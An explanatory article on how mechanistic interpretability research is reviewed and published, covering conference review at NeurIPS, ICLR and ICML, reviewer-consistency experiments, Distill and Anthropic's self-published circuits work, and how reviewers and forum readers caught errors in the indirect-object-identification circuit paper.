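# Peer review and conference venues for mechanistic interpretability papers

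## How machine learning papers are reviewed and published

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behavior by studying its internal computations. Networks learn from data instead of following written rules, so developers can build one that works without knowing how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network: knowing its mechanisms should let a person predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. The paper divides the work into decomposing the network, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Peer review mostly concerns the testing, because reviewers read a finished explanation and must decide whether the evidence supports it.

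Until about mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research came out as web articles, forum posts and preprints, with no formal review. Researchers now submit much of it to the large general machine learning conferences, where reviewers may not know the subject well and judge it by rules written for every kind of paper.

A typical finding in the field is a circuit, a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behavior. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In their account, some heads respond to the second occurrence of "John", others use that signal to steer later heads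 away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

The usual test of such an account is activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run to see whether the output changes. A researcher first runs the model on the sentence above and stores the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs the model on a sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", replaces the same head's output with the stored one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "John" back toward "Mary". A large shift is evidence that the head carries information about which name to produce, while no shift suggests that the head does not matter here or that another head makes up for it.

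A successful patch shows that swapping a value in the network changes the output on the tested prompts. It does not establish that the model relies on that value in ordinary use, because the swap can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Researchers use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that passes its own test but does not describe what the model normally does. The result also depends on which prompts the researcher pairs, how much of the network they swap and how they measure the change, and a reviewer has to judge all of these choices from a few pages of text.

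### One paper through NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general conferences, all annual, are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations).

Under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, authors upload a single PDF to OpenReview, the website many machine learning venues use for reviewing. The main text can be up to nine pages, not counting references and appendices. Authors also choose a contribution type. One option is "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding why something failed. NeurIPS warns that it expects the bar for these papers to be high.

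Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. If a paper reveals who wrote it, the organizers reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. However, the team may post the same paper as a preprint under their own names. NeurIPS only asks reviewers not to look for it and authors not to advertise it aggressively. Interpretability is a small field whose researchers are active online, so papers are probably less anonymous than the rules suggest.

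Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organizers match them with submissions. Each reviewer then rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and states their confidence on a scale of 1 to 5. A 3 on the confidence scale means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the math and other details. Reviewers also don't have to read the supplementary material, where a circuit paper may well put many of its control experiments.

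The reviews go to an area chair, who weighs them and recommends acceptance or rejection. Since 2026, the area chair has also written a first assessment before the authors respond, a step that NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes as a pilot. The assessment lists the concerns that would decide the outcome, such as a missing baseline or a doubtful proof, and comes close to a promise that the authors can leave the rest unanswered. For a paper heading toward rejection, the area chair is supposed to say so and to add that pointing out further strengths will not help if the main concerns are correct.

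The authors then write a rebuttal, answering each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can report new experiments but cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. The reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper with the authors, then continue in private. The area chair writes a final assessment and goes over it with a senior area chair. The program chairs, who run the conference, settle the difficult cases.

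Area chairs do not have to follow reviewers' scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that many area chairs fought for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully. Others found serious problems after the rebuttal that no reviewer had caught, and the conference rejected some highly rated papers as a result. Authors could not respond to these problems because another round would have added weeks to the schedule. The program chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with persistent authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. A higher score after a rebuttal is therefore weak evidence that the rebuttal persuaded the reviewer.

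The main track of NeurIPS 2025 received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. The conference had received 9,467 submissions in 2020. The 2025 program drew on 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 submissions per area chair. The program chairs acknowledged that growth makes the process noisier. They had recruited more first-time area chairs, and they wrote that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming, a description that fits mechanistic interpretability fairly well.

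Acceptance rates from different conferences are hard to compare because they depend on whether the total includes withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. ICLR (2026) reported a rate of 27.4%, or 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organizers desk-rejected 779. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 38.9%.

### What the conferences make public

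ICLR is the most open of the three. Under its 2027 guidelines, unsigned reviews appear on OpenReview at the start of the discussion period, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. Authors can revise their paper during the discussion. Afterwards, every submission stays online with its authors' names, even if it was rejected or withdrawn.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the area chair's assessment and the discussion with the authors for accepted papers. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to opt in to making the same material public. At ICML in 2026, submissions stay private during review. Only accepted papers become public, along with the manuscript as first submitted, the anonymized reviews and the rebuttal. ICML introduced this practice in 2025, when authors could also opt in for rejected papers.

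The public record of errors found by reviewers is uneven. If reviewers find a fatal error in a circuit paper and the conference rejects it, outsiders may never learn about the error if the paper was submitted to ICML, whereas ICLR keeps the reviews online permanently.

The review scores on record for ICLR 2026 do not reflect authors' replies to reviewers. Partway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. The program chairs froze the discussion, returned every score to its value before the rebuttal and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The overall pattern of acceptances was similar to earlier years.

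### What acceptance certifies

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. It is evidence only that they were willing to put their names to the work by a certain date.

Workshop papers cause more confusion, because people often describe them by the name of the host conference. A workshop is a small meeting on one theme, usually a day long, held alongside a conference. The conference selects the workshops, and each workshop then issues its own call for papers and sets its own standard for acceptance. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, with at least two reviewers for each proposal, using criteria such as the theme, speakers and organizers. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning that they have no formal proceedings and their papers can still go to a conference or journal later. "NeurIPS workshop" on a CV means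 that a group of specialists found the work worth discussing, but not that the paper went through the conference review process described above.

Acceptance at the main conference certifies more, but it combines two judgments. The ICLR program chairs, in explaining their policies for 2027, separated correctness (whether convincing evidence supports the main claims) from significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They called correctness mostly objective but sometimes very laborious to verify, and significance entirely subjective. Because a single accept decision covers both, a reader cannot tell from it how much of the reviewers' effort went into checking the claims and how much into judging whether they were interesting. The chairs' list of purposes for peer review also includes giving non-experts a signal of credibility and helping institutions award jobs and grants,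 both of which rely on the judgment of correctness.

Journals have no annual deadline, so reviewers can ask for new experiments and wait for them. The best-known journals in the field are the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which gives more weight to the support for a paper's claims than to its likely impact. Journal papers can now also be presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers for presentation, 64 of them from TMLR. One of the 64, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is about methods for finding circuits.

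### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has tested twice how much the decision on a paper depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, and 166 completed the process. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same range of expertise. Authors in the experiment wrote two rebuttals, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

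The program chairs for 2021 repeated the experiment on a larger sample, again about 10% of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports results very close to the earlier ones.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 papers | 99 papers |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 papers | 203 papers |
| Share of all papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23% |
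| Chance that the other committee rejected an accepted paper | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last row shows how often one committee rejected a paper that the other had accepted. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one committee accepted another 203. That makes 401 acceptances, since each of the 99 papers counts twice. In 203 of those 401 cases, or 50.6%, the other committee rejected the paper, so a paper that one committee accepted had about an even chance of rejection by the other.

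The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, roughly 23%, the second would have rejected about 77% of the first one's choices. Rejections were also more consistent than acceptances, partly because most papers get rejected. The committees split on 23% of roughly 880 papers, so a paper that one committee rejected had only about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other.

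Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' individual opinions. They modeled each score as a sum of three parts,

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's personal view of the paper,

and estimated how much each part contributed to the variation in scores. The variances came out at 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal view. Once they had corrected for leniency, then, about half of the variation reflected an opinion that other reviewers did not share. They also compared scores with later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers they found no significant correlation (0.051, with a standard error of 0.049), while among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Their reading was that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and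 poor at identifying strong ones.

Both experiments covered machine learning as a whole and took place before mechanistic interpretability papers were common at these conferences. There is no obvious reason to expect reviewers to agree more about a newer subject, but nobody has measured whether they do.

The more serious limit is that neither experiment had an independent standard of which papers were right. A split decision might mean that one committee found a real flaw, or only that its members had different tastes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Similarly, if a circuit paper reported its patching results accurately but drew the wrong explanation from them, both committees could accept it, and their decisions would count as consistent. Cortes and Lawrence also see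 some value in disagreement, since errors that vary from one committee to the next do not shut out the same kind of paper every time.

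## Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread: publishing outside conferences

The researchers who founded mechanistic interpretability mostly published outside conferences, first in Distill, an online machine learning journal that launched in 2017 and stopped accepting submissions in 2021. One of its editors, Chris Olah, worked on interpretability at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, where his team publishes its articles on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

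### How Distill reviewed articles

Distill's editors believed researchers got too little credit for explanations, visualizations and interactive articles because institutions did not treat them as real publications. They hoped a peer-reviewed journal would change this. A Distill article was a web page of any length, often with interactive diagrams. Some came with notebooks that let readers rerun the experiments in a browser.

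Distill's submission guidelines describe three stages of review. An editor first decided whether a submission suited the journal, which took one to four weeks. The editor then recruited outside reviewers, and this stage took one to three months. The reviewers judged whether the article advanced the research community's discussion, how well it communicated, and its scientific integrity. To assess integrity, they had to check that the high-level description matched the results and that the authors were open about weaknesses. After publication, readers could raise further problems, and the journal could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author did not address it.

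Distill reviewed submissions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. It made the reviews public when it published an article, while researchers whose work was not published could choose whether to share their reviews. The public record therefore overrepresented accepted work, as it does at NeurIPS and ICML.

Distill had published only 12 papers by August 2018, when its editors wrote in Distill (2018) that mentoring for a single article could take 20 to 80 hours of volunteer time. Sam Greydanus, who worked with Olah and other editors on an article, recalled in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) deleting everything and starting again a couple of times. The mentors also had to decide whether to accept the work, and some authors waited a long time for an answer. The editors dropped the mentoring policy in 2018. They also arranged to bring in outside researchers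 as acting editors, because conflicts of interest were common in such a small community.

### Publishing the argument about a paper

Distill's most ambitious experiment with review concerned a paper it had not published, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT posted as a preprint in May 2019. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The paper traced these failures to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help to predict the right answer but are brittle and meaningless to people. Many researchers had thought of the failures as bugs that better models would not have.

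In the main experiment, the MIT team altered each training image slightly so that an existing network would assign it to another class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabeled. A new network trained only on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary test images, so the alterations must have contained information that also holds for ordinary images.

Olah and Ludwig Schubert, another Distill editor, invited comments from researchers who were already studying the results and from other experts. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) contains six comments, each with the original authors' reply. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first. They independently rewrote the main experiment and got the same result, and nobody reported a failed replication.

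Goh also tested whether the alteration might introduce a faint trace of ordinary, robust features when the new labels are random, which the new network could learn from instead. Goh found a small effect, but no evidence of it in a second version of the experiment, where all images of a given class got the same new label. Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing about real images, which suggested that some adversarial examples are bugs.

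Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they said they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the dataset. They promised to make both points explicit in their original paper, and posted a new version six days after the discussion appeared. They also ran new experiments in reply to a comment about image style transfer.

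NeurIPS accepted the same paper for its December 2019 meeting. In a one-paragraph assessment, which NeurIPS (2019) published, the area chair noted that the reviewers had agreed early on the paper's merits and urged the authors to make the changes they had promised. The comparison with Distill is a little unfair to NeurIPS, since the paragraph sums up separate reviews. Distill had also picked a paper that researchers around the world were already discussing, and whose authors had released their code, models and data. Some commenters spent weeks on it, which a conference with thousands of submissions could not expect for each one.

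### The Circuits thread

In March 2020, Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of linked articles in Distill. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), proposed studying a neural network roughly as a biologist studies cells, by examining single neurons and the connections between them. Its main subject was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons.

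Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the thread. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Many researchers had begun to distrust those methods.

A typical finding in the thread concerned one small family of neurons, such as those that respond to curves. According to the thread's Distill page, the short articles were published together because such topics are narrow for a machine learning paper. The articles also built on each other, with an early one sorting the neurons in the first five layers into groups and later ones examining particular groups in detail.

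*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for the narrow claim that a family of neurons detects curves. For example, images that the researchers generated to excite these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next in the family became active. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original neurons. This last test is probably the most convincing, because they could not have set the weights knowing only which images excite the neurons.

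Olah and colleagues acknowledged that interpretability had no shared standard for judging results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah's group proposed borrowing from natural science and making falsifiable claims about small parts of a network. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when the weights change. A conference reviewer in 2020 would have had no agreed test to apply to such a paper.

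The thread had few editorial controls of its own. Earlier authors in the thread decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The editors told readers to treat the content as early, exploratory research. They also invited critical commentary from experts in neighboring fields, but the thread's page lists nine articles and no separate commentaries. Much of the criticism seems to have arrived in conversation or on the project's open Slack channel, and readers mostly cannot see it. *Zoom In* thanks neuroscientists for lessons about methodological weaknesses in the work, including Brian Wandell, who had pressed the team about tuning curves (graphs of how a neuron's response changes as the stimulus changes).

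### Why the editors stopped

Distill stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. In Distill (2021), the editors wrote that volunteers had burned out, partly because of conflicting goals. They wanted to help authors but also had to reject them. They also wanted to publish their own articles, but critics saw this as a journal promoting its editors, so the editors held back several pieces they thought readers would value. Review had also become as slow as at an ordinary journal.

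The editors also no longer believed their original theory that Distill's status as a journal would help its articles be taken seriously. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by Distill's being a journal.

The editors concluded that most authors should publish their own work after asking colleagues for comments. Authors have a strong reason to organize such a review quickly, and colleagues concentrate on helping someone they know, whereas formal reviewers are often overloaded and have no reason to hurry. The editors accepted that formal review can catch errors, filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups engage with each other's criticism, but they doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits. They suggested concentrating reviewers' effort on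 important or controversial papers.

The adversarial examples discussion supports that last suggestion. The argument for informal review is weaker for researchers who have no well-placed colleagues to ask. The editors themselves mentioned that double-blind review may be fairer, and informal review among acquaintances loses that possible advantage.

### Outside comments on "Toy Models of Superposition"

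Several researchers from the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic, which has published the Transformer Circuits Thread since 2021. On its home page, the team names the Distill thread as the inspiration and argues that interpretability benefits from interactive articles. The new thread covers transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It has no editor independent of Anthropic, but for some major articles the team has invited outside researchers to comment and published their comments with the article.

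*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022), is the fullest example. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. The team trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which caused some interference between features.

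The authors invited comments from researchers they had discussed early results with. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced core experiments. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so an error in Anthropic's code would probably have shown up.

Some comments also contributed new findings. Sachan found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with another activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. McGrath found an exact solution for the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The solution included an outcome the authors had not expected, in which the network gives both features nearly the same weight and so confuses them.

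Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained a pattern that the authors had only observed. They had measured how much of a dimension each feature gets with the formula

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the vector that represents feature i and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1. Two features of equal length that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions score ½ each. The scores seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the network packed its features efficiently. Zhang showed that for evenly spread vectors, D_i is roughly the same as the leverage score, a standard quantity in linear algebra, and leverage scores always have this sum when the vectors span the whole space.

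Probably the most consequential comment came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They had built data from known features and recovered those features almost exactly with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's internal values using a few features from a large dictionary. Their first attempt on a real language model was inconclusive. A forum post, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, later reproduced the experiment on artificial data and released code, since the original code was proprietary. Anthropic turned to the same general approach and credited Sharkey and colleagues with helpful comments in a later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In 2023 it published "Towards Monosemanticity", its first major article on sparse autoencoders.

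This was a more thorough check of the experiments than most conference papers receive, but it was also a friendly one. No commenter disputed the main conclusion, and original authors helped write two of the comments. The replications confirmed how the toy networks behave, but the original authors left open how far real language models behave the same way, which a skeptical conference reviewer would probably have questioned first.

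### Updates written for a lab meeting

Anthropic's team also publishes collections of short notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some notes describe work in progress, and others make points too minor for the team ever to write up as a paper. The team made the same request in *Circuits Updates* (June 2026).

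These notes can matter more than the request implies. For example, the April 2024 collection revised the method for training sparse autoencoders from "Towards Monosemanticity". When the team trained large dictionaries with the old method, many features were often near-duplicates or "dead", meaning they never became active. The new method no longer required each feature's output vector to have length one, and it included that length in the penalty that keeps most features inactive. The team warned that it had not tested every choice separately.

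Labeling the work this way is honest, and publishing it early gets useful details to other researchers months before a paper would. But a conference submission that relies on the recipe may cite it like a finished article, and a reviewer who does not follow the link will not see the warning.

### The large articles of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced a method for following a language model's computation by replacing some of the model's layers with a more interpretable substitute. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained their own substitutes for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens (word fragments) of text for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. Their paper cites *Circuit Tracing* as published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, with no journal or conference.

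*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, has a clearer record of outside review. The researchers identified a set of internal representations, the "J-space", that Claude is disposed to put into words. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. They compared the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when it becomes available to the whole brain.

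*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three sets of comments on the article, all invited by Anthropic. The commenters include neuroscientists, researchers on AI consciousness, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache went through several rounds of questions with Anthropic before publication. They write that the article changed partly in response, and they marked the passages they added to their commentary after their first draft.

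One of their objections was that the article had not shown that information enters the J-space all at once or not at all, as the theory predicts. New analyses then showed that the model's early layers represent an ambiguous input as ambiguous, while the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation. They also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was high compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Further analysis suggested that the 25 concepts amount to about six coherent ideas. A good conference rebuttal period should produce this kind of exchange, and here readers can see which results came after which objection.

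Dehaene and Naccache were unusually well qualified to comment on the article, but they had also helped develop the theory that inspired it. They called its finding a landmark in consciousness research. Anthropic made the decision to publish, and could have done so whatever they concluded.

### The dispute over publishing this way

Olah and the other Distill editors made the main argument for self-publication, that authors can move quickly and choose a format that suits the work. The evidence in *Zoom In* would not fit within NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and its interactive figures would be even harder to include. Authors who self-publish can also seek reviews from the right experts anywhere, whereas a conference chooses reviewers from its own pool, which is unlikely to include, for example, the neuroscientists behind a theory of consciousness.

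The neuroscientist Erik Hoel criticized the July 2026 article in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. His main objection was that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. He also complained that research is getting harder to tell apart from press releases, and that the article was too long for a critic to answer promptly. So the freedom to publish at any length puts outsiders at a disadvantage, since they could start reading only at publication, weeks after the commenters Anthropic chose had seen the work.

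Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a different drawback. While mechanistic interpretability was published and discussed on blogs, forums and chat servers, many researchers who studied language models in the older academic field did not know it existed, so they could not object to it. Some later complained that it repeated their own work.

There were also few independent specialists. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. A conference would have had to draw reviewers from the same people, but it would have chosen them itself and hidden their names from the authors. ICLR would also have kept the reviewers' objections online if it had rejected the paper. When a company publishes its own work, outsiders can't tell whom it asked for comments, who declined, or whether a critic persuaded the team to drop an article.

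## From forum post to conference paper: what the first reviewers said

Few interpretability researchers had a company website to publish on. Many posted their results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites popular with people worried about the risks of advanced AI. In early 2023, these researchers argued about whether to submit to conferences as well. ICLR was accepting some of the community's first papers at about the same time, and the reviews of one of them are directly relevant to that argument.

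### The argument over submitting

David Krueger, a machine learning academic, started one of the longer debates with *Publish or perish*, a short post urging alignment researchers to make their work easier for existing academic communities to understand. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and many people in the field saw mechanistic interpretability as part of that work.

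The fullest reply came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. The researcher thought that getting results into a conference could halve some people's research output, or do worse if it changed which problems they chose. The researcher also argued that alignment researchers, like climate modelers, should spend most of their time working with each other in their own jargon, because outsiders cannot follow much of the important technical work. If that is right, a reviewer from elsewhere in machine learning has little to add. The researcher expected a clearly written blog post to reach outsiders about as well as a paper would, and to take far less time.

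Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, answered that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only how publishing affects them will publish too little. This commenter also thought researchers could easily mistake their work for progress when reviewers would quickly show that it repeated earlier research or was not fully thought out. The two agreed that a preprint was often a good choice, although it brings less feedback than a submission.

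Other readers discussed incentives. One concluded that funders would have to make grants conditional on legible results, and another disliked that idea. A third wanted to keep the forum's speed and use tags to separate long, rigorous work from quick write-ups.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan raised a different worry, that interpretability findings might help developers build more powerful AI. In a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalled that their discussion began after people on Twitter became concerned about H3, a language model design that seemed to have benefited from interpretability research. Chan did not think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. The two recommended that if work had a high potential to advance capabilities, researchers should first show it to a few trusted people and organizations, and that they should publish the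 rest widely. This worry applies to forum posts as much as to conference papers, so it is no reason to keep a finding from reviewers once it is on a public website.

### Two papers at ICLR 2023

Kevin Wang and colleagues submitted a paper on how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John", a task they call indirect object identification. The preprint, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), sorts the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes. They tested whether the circuit alone did as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it included everything the model used for the task (completeness), and whether it contained anything unnecessary (minimality). On the faithfulness test, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's average score. In a companion forum post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they wrote that the three tests partially validated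 the circuit but showed gaps in their understanding.

The second paper concerned grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, using identities such as

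cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" confirms its account of the network's algorithm by removing parts of the computation. It then uses the algorithm to define measures of progress that begin to change before the network's sudden improvement. The mechanism behind the improvement therefore forms gradually, although the improvement looks abrupt from outside.

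ICLR gave the grokking paper an oral presentation and the label "notable top 25%", which refers to accepted papers rather than all submissions. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, the conference received 4,955 submissions and accepted 1,575. Of the accepted papers, 280 got this label and another 91 got the "top 5%" label. Those 371 papers make up about a quarter of accepted papers and 7.5% of submissions.

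One researcher who helped with the circuit paper's rebuttals considered the two papers the joint first in mechanistic interpretability at a top conference. This leaves out related work by natural language processing researchers, who had been publishing at academic venues for years.

### Errors that a reviewer caught

The same researcher described the circuit paper's reviews in a comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, and singled out two critical posts by an anonymous reviewer labelled jy1a. Among other points, the reviewer argued that the paper defined its task incorrectly.

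The submission had said, roughly, that the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The experiments measured something weaker. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the authors looked at

logit difference = score of "Mary" − score of "John".

A positive difference means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". "Mary" may still be an unlikely continuation, because the model might give "the" or "him" a higher probability than either name. The researcher who helped with the rebuttals agreed the original definition was wrong, and recalled that this reviewer prompted the authors to correct it, only near the end of the process.

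The reviewer also questioned the comparison between the circuit and the full model, which averaged the logit difference over many prompts for each and then compared the two averages. Suppose the model scores 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 5 on one and 1 on the other. Both averages are 3, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, although it is off by 2 on each prompt. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt would reveal the mismatch, and the researcher who helped with the rebuttals acknowledged that the circuit does much worse on that measure.

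This second objection is more debatable than the first. The same researcher still considered the average logit difference the right choice, arguing that explaining why a model performs well does not require explaining the random variation around its performance. That variation does need explaining, however, if the aim is to understand why the model sometimes fails.

ICLR's program chairs accepted the paper but asked for "a stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and told the authors to justify or tone down several claims. A researcher who helped with the rebuttal said that review did weaken a number of strong claims, and that the experience improved their opinion of academic peer review.

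Some differences between versions are harder to attribute to reviewers. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on ICLR's website mentions 28 attention heads and a task "that requires logical reasoning". The preprint lists 26 heads and doesn't mention logical reasoning. The preprint is dated November 1, 2022, well before the conference finished reviewing, so the authors may have made both changes on their own.

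The authors also reported a mistake in earlier versions. To test whether a head mattered, they had replaced its output with its average output over prompts of the same kind. A name appears twice in every such prompt, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated. Replacing the output of the heads that detect repetition therefore changed almost nothing, and those heads wrongly appeared unimportant. The authors fixed this by averaging over prompts with three different names, such as "John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". A reader who saw only the final result would have been unlikely to notice the original problem.

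### What forum readers caught

Forum readers checked the same work faster than the conference reviewers did. The companion post included an example meant to make the model fail. The circuit picks the name that appears only once, so the researchers predicted that repeating the right name in an extra sentence would cause errors. As predicted, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts.

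One reader typed the published example into the model and could not reproduce the effect because the authors had repeated the wrong name. They corrected the post. The reader also asked whether the circuit was incomplete. An author replied in the thread that it was, in the sense that the team had always averaged over many prompts and could not explain how the model behaved on each one. Different sentence structures might use somewhat different circuits. jy1a raised a similar objection to the averages.

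The forum exchange led to a corrected typo and a useful admission in the comments. But the reviewer could delay or block acceptance, and the program chairs made the authors rewrite the paper itself. Most people who cite the circuit will read the paper and not the comments on the companion post.

### Small models and single tasks

One could object that both ICLR papers explain very little, since one covers a single kind of sentence in GPT-2 small and the other networks that can only do modular addition. Both teams largely agreed. The circuit team called its approach "streetlight interpretability" because it had chosen a task that looked easy to interpret, and warned that the task was probably unrepresentative of what language models do.

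Nanda made a similar point in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the forum post behind the grokking paper. Nanda was proud of the paper but thought people often overrated it. Nanda considered grokking a partly lucky choice of topic, because researchers already cared about it for other reasons and the networks were unusually easy to interpret. This may help explain the paper's reception at ICLR, since a reviewer with no interest in circuits could still want to know why grokking happens.

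The seriousness of the objection depends on the claim. A single example is enough to show that something can happen, as when the circuit team saw one attention head take over after they disabled another. But showing that circuits found on one task describe how the model works in general takes more evidence. Later researchers tested several versions of that broader claim.

| Later test | Result |
|---|---|
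| One of the circuit paper's authors applied a stricter check, causal scrubbing | The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference in one version and 22% in another |
| A forum user ran about 9 million prompts built from the paper's templates and names | GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them |
| Researchers changed the prompt format | The model reused the circuit's components and added some new input connections |

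Causal scrubbing replaces values throughout the network with values from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. If the explanation is complete, performance should not fall. A drop from 87% on the original test to 50% or less suggests the circuit leaves out something important, although the results varied widely between prompts. The reviewers could not have asked for this check, because the circuit paper helped inspire the method.

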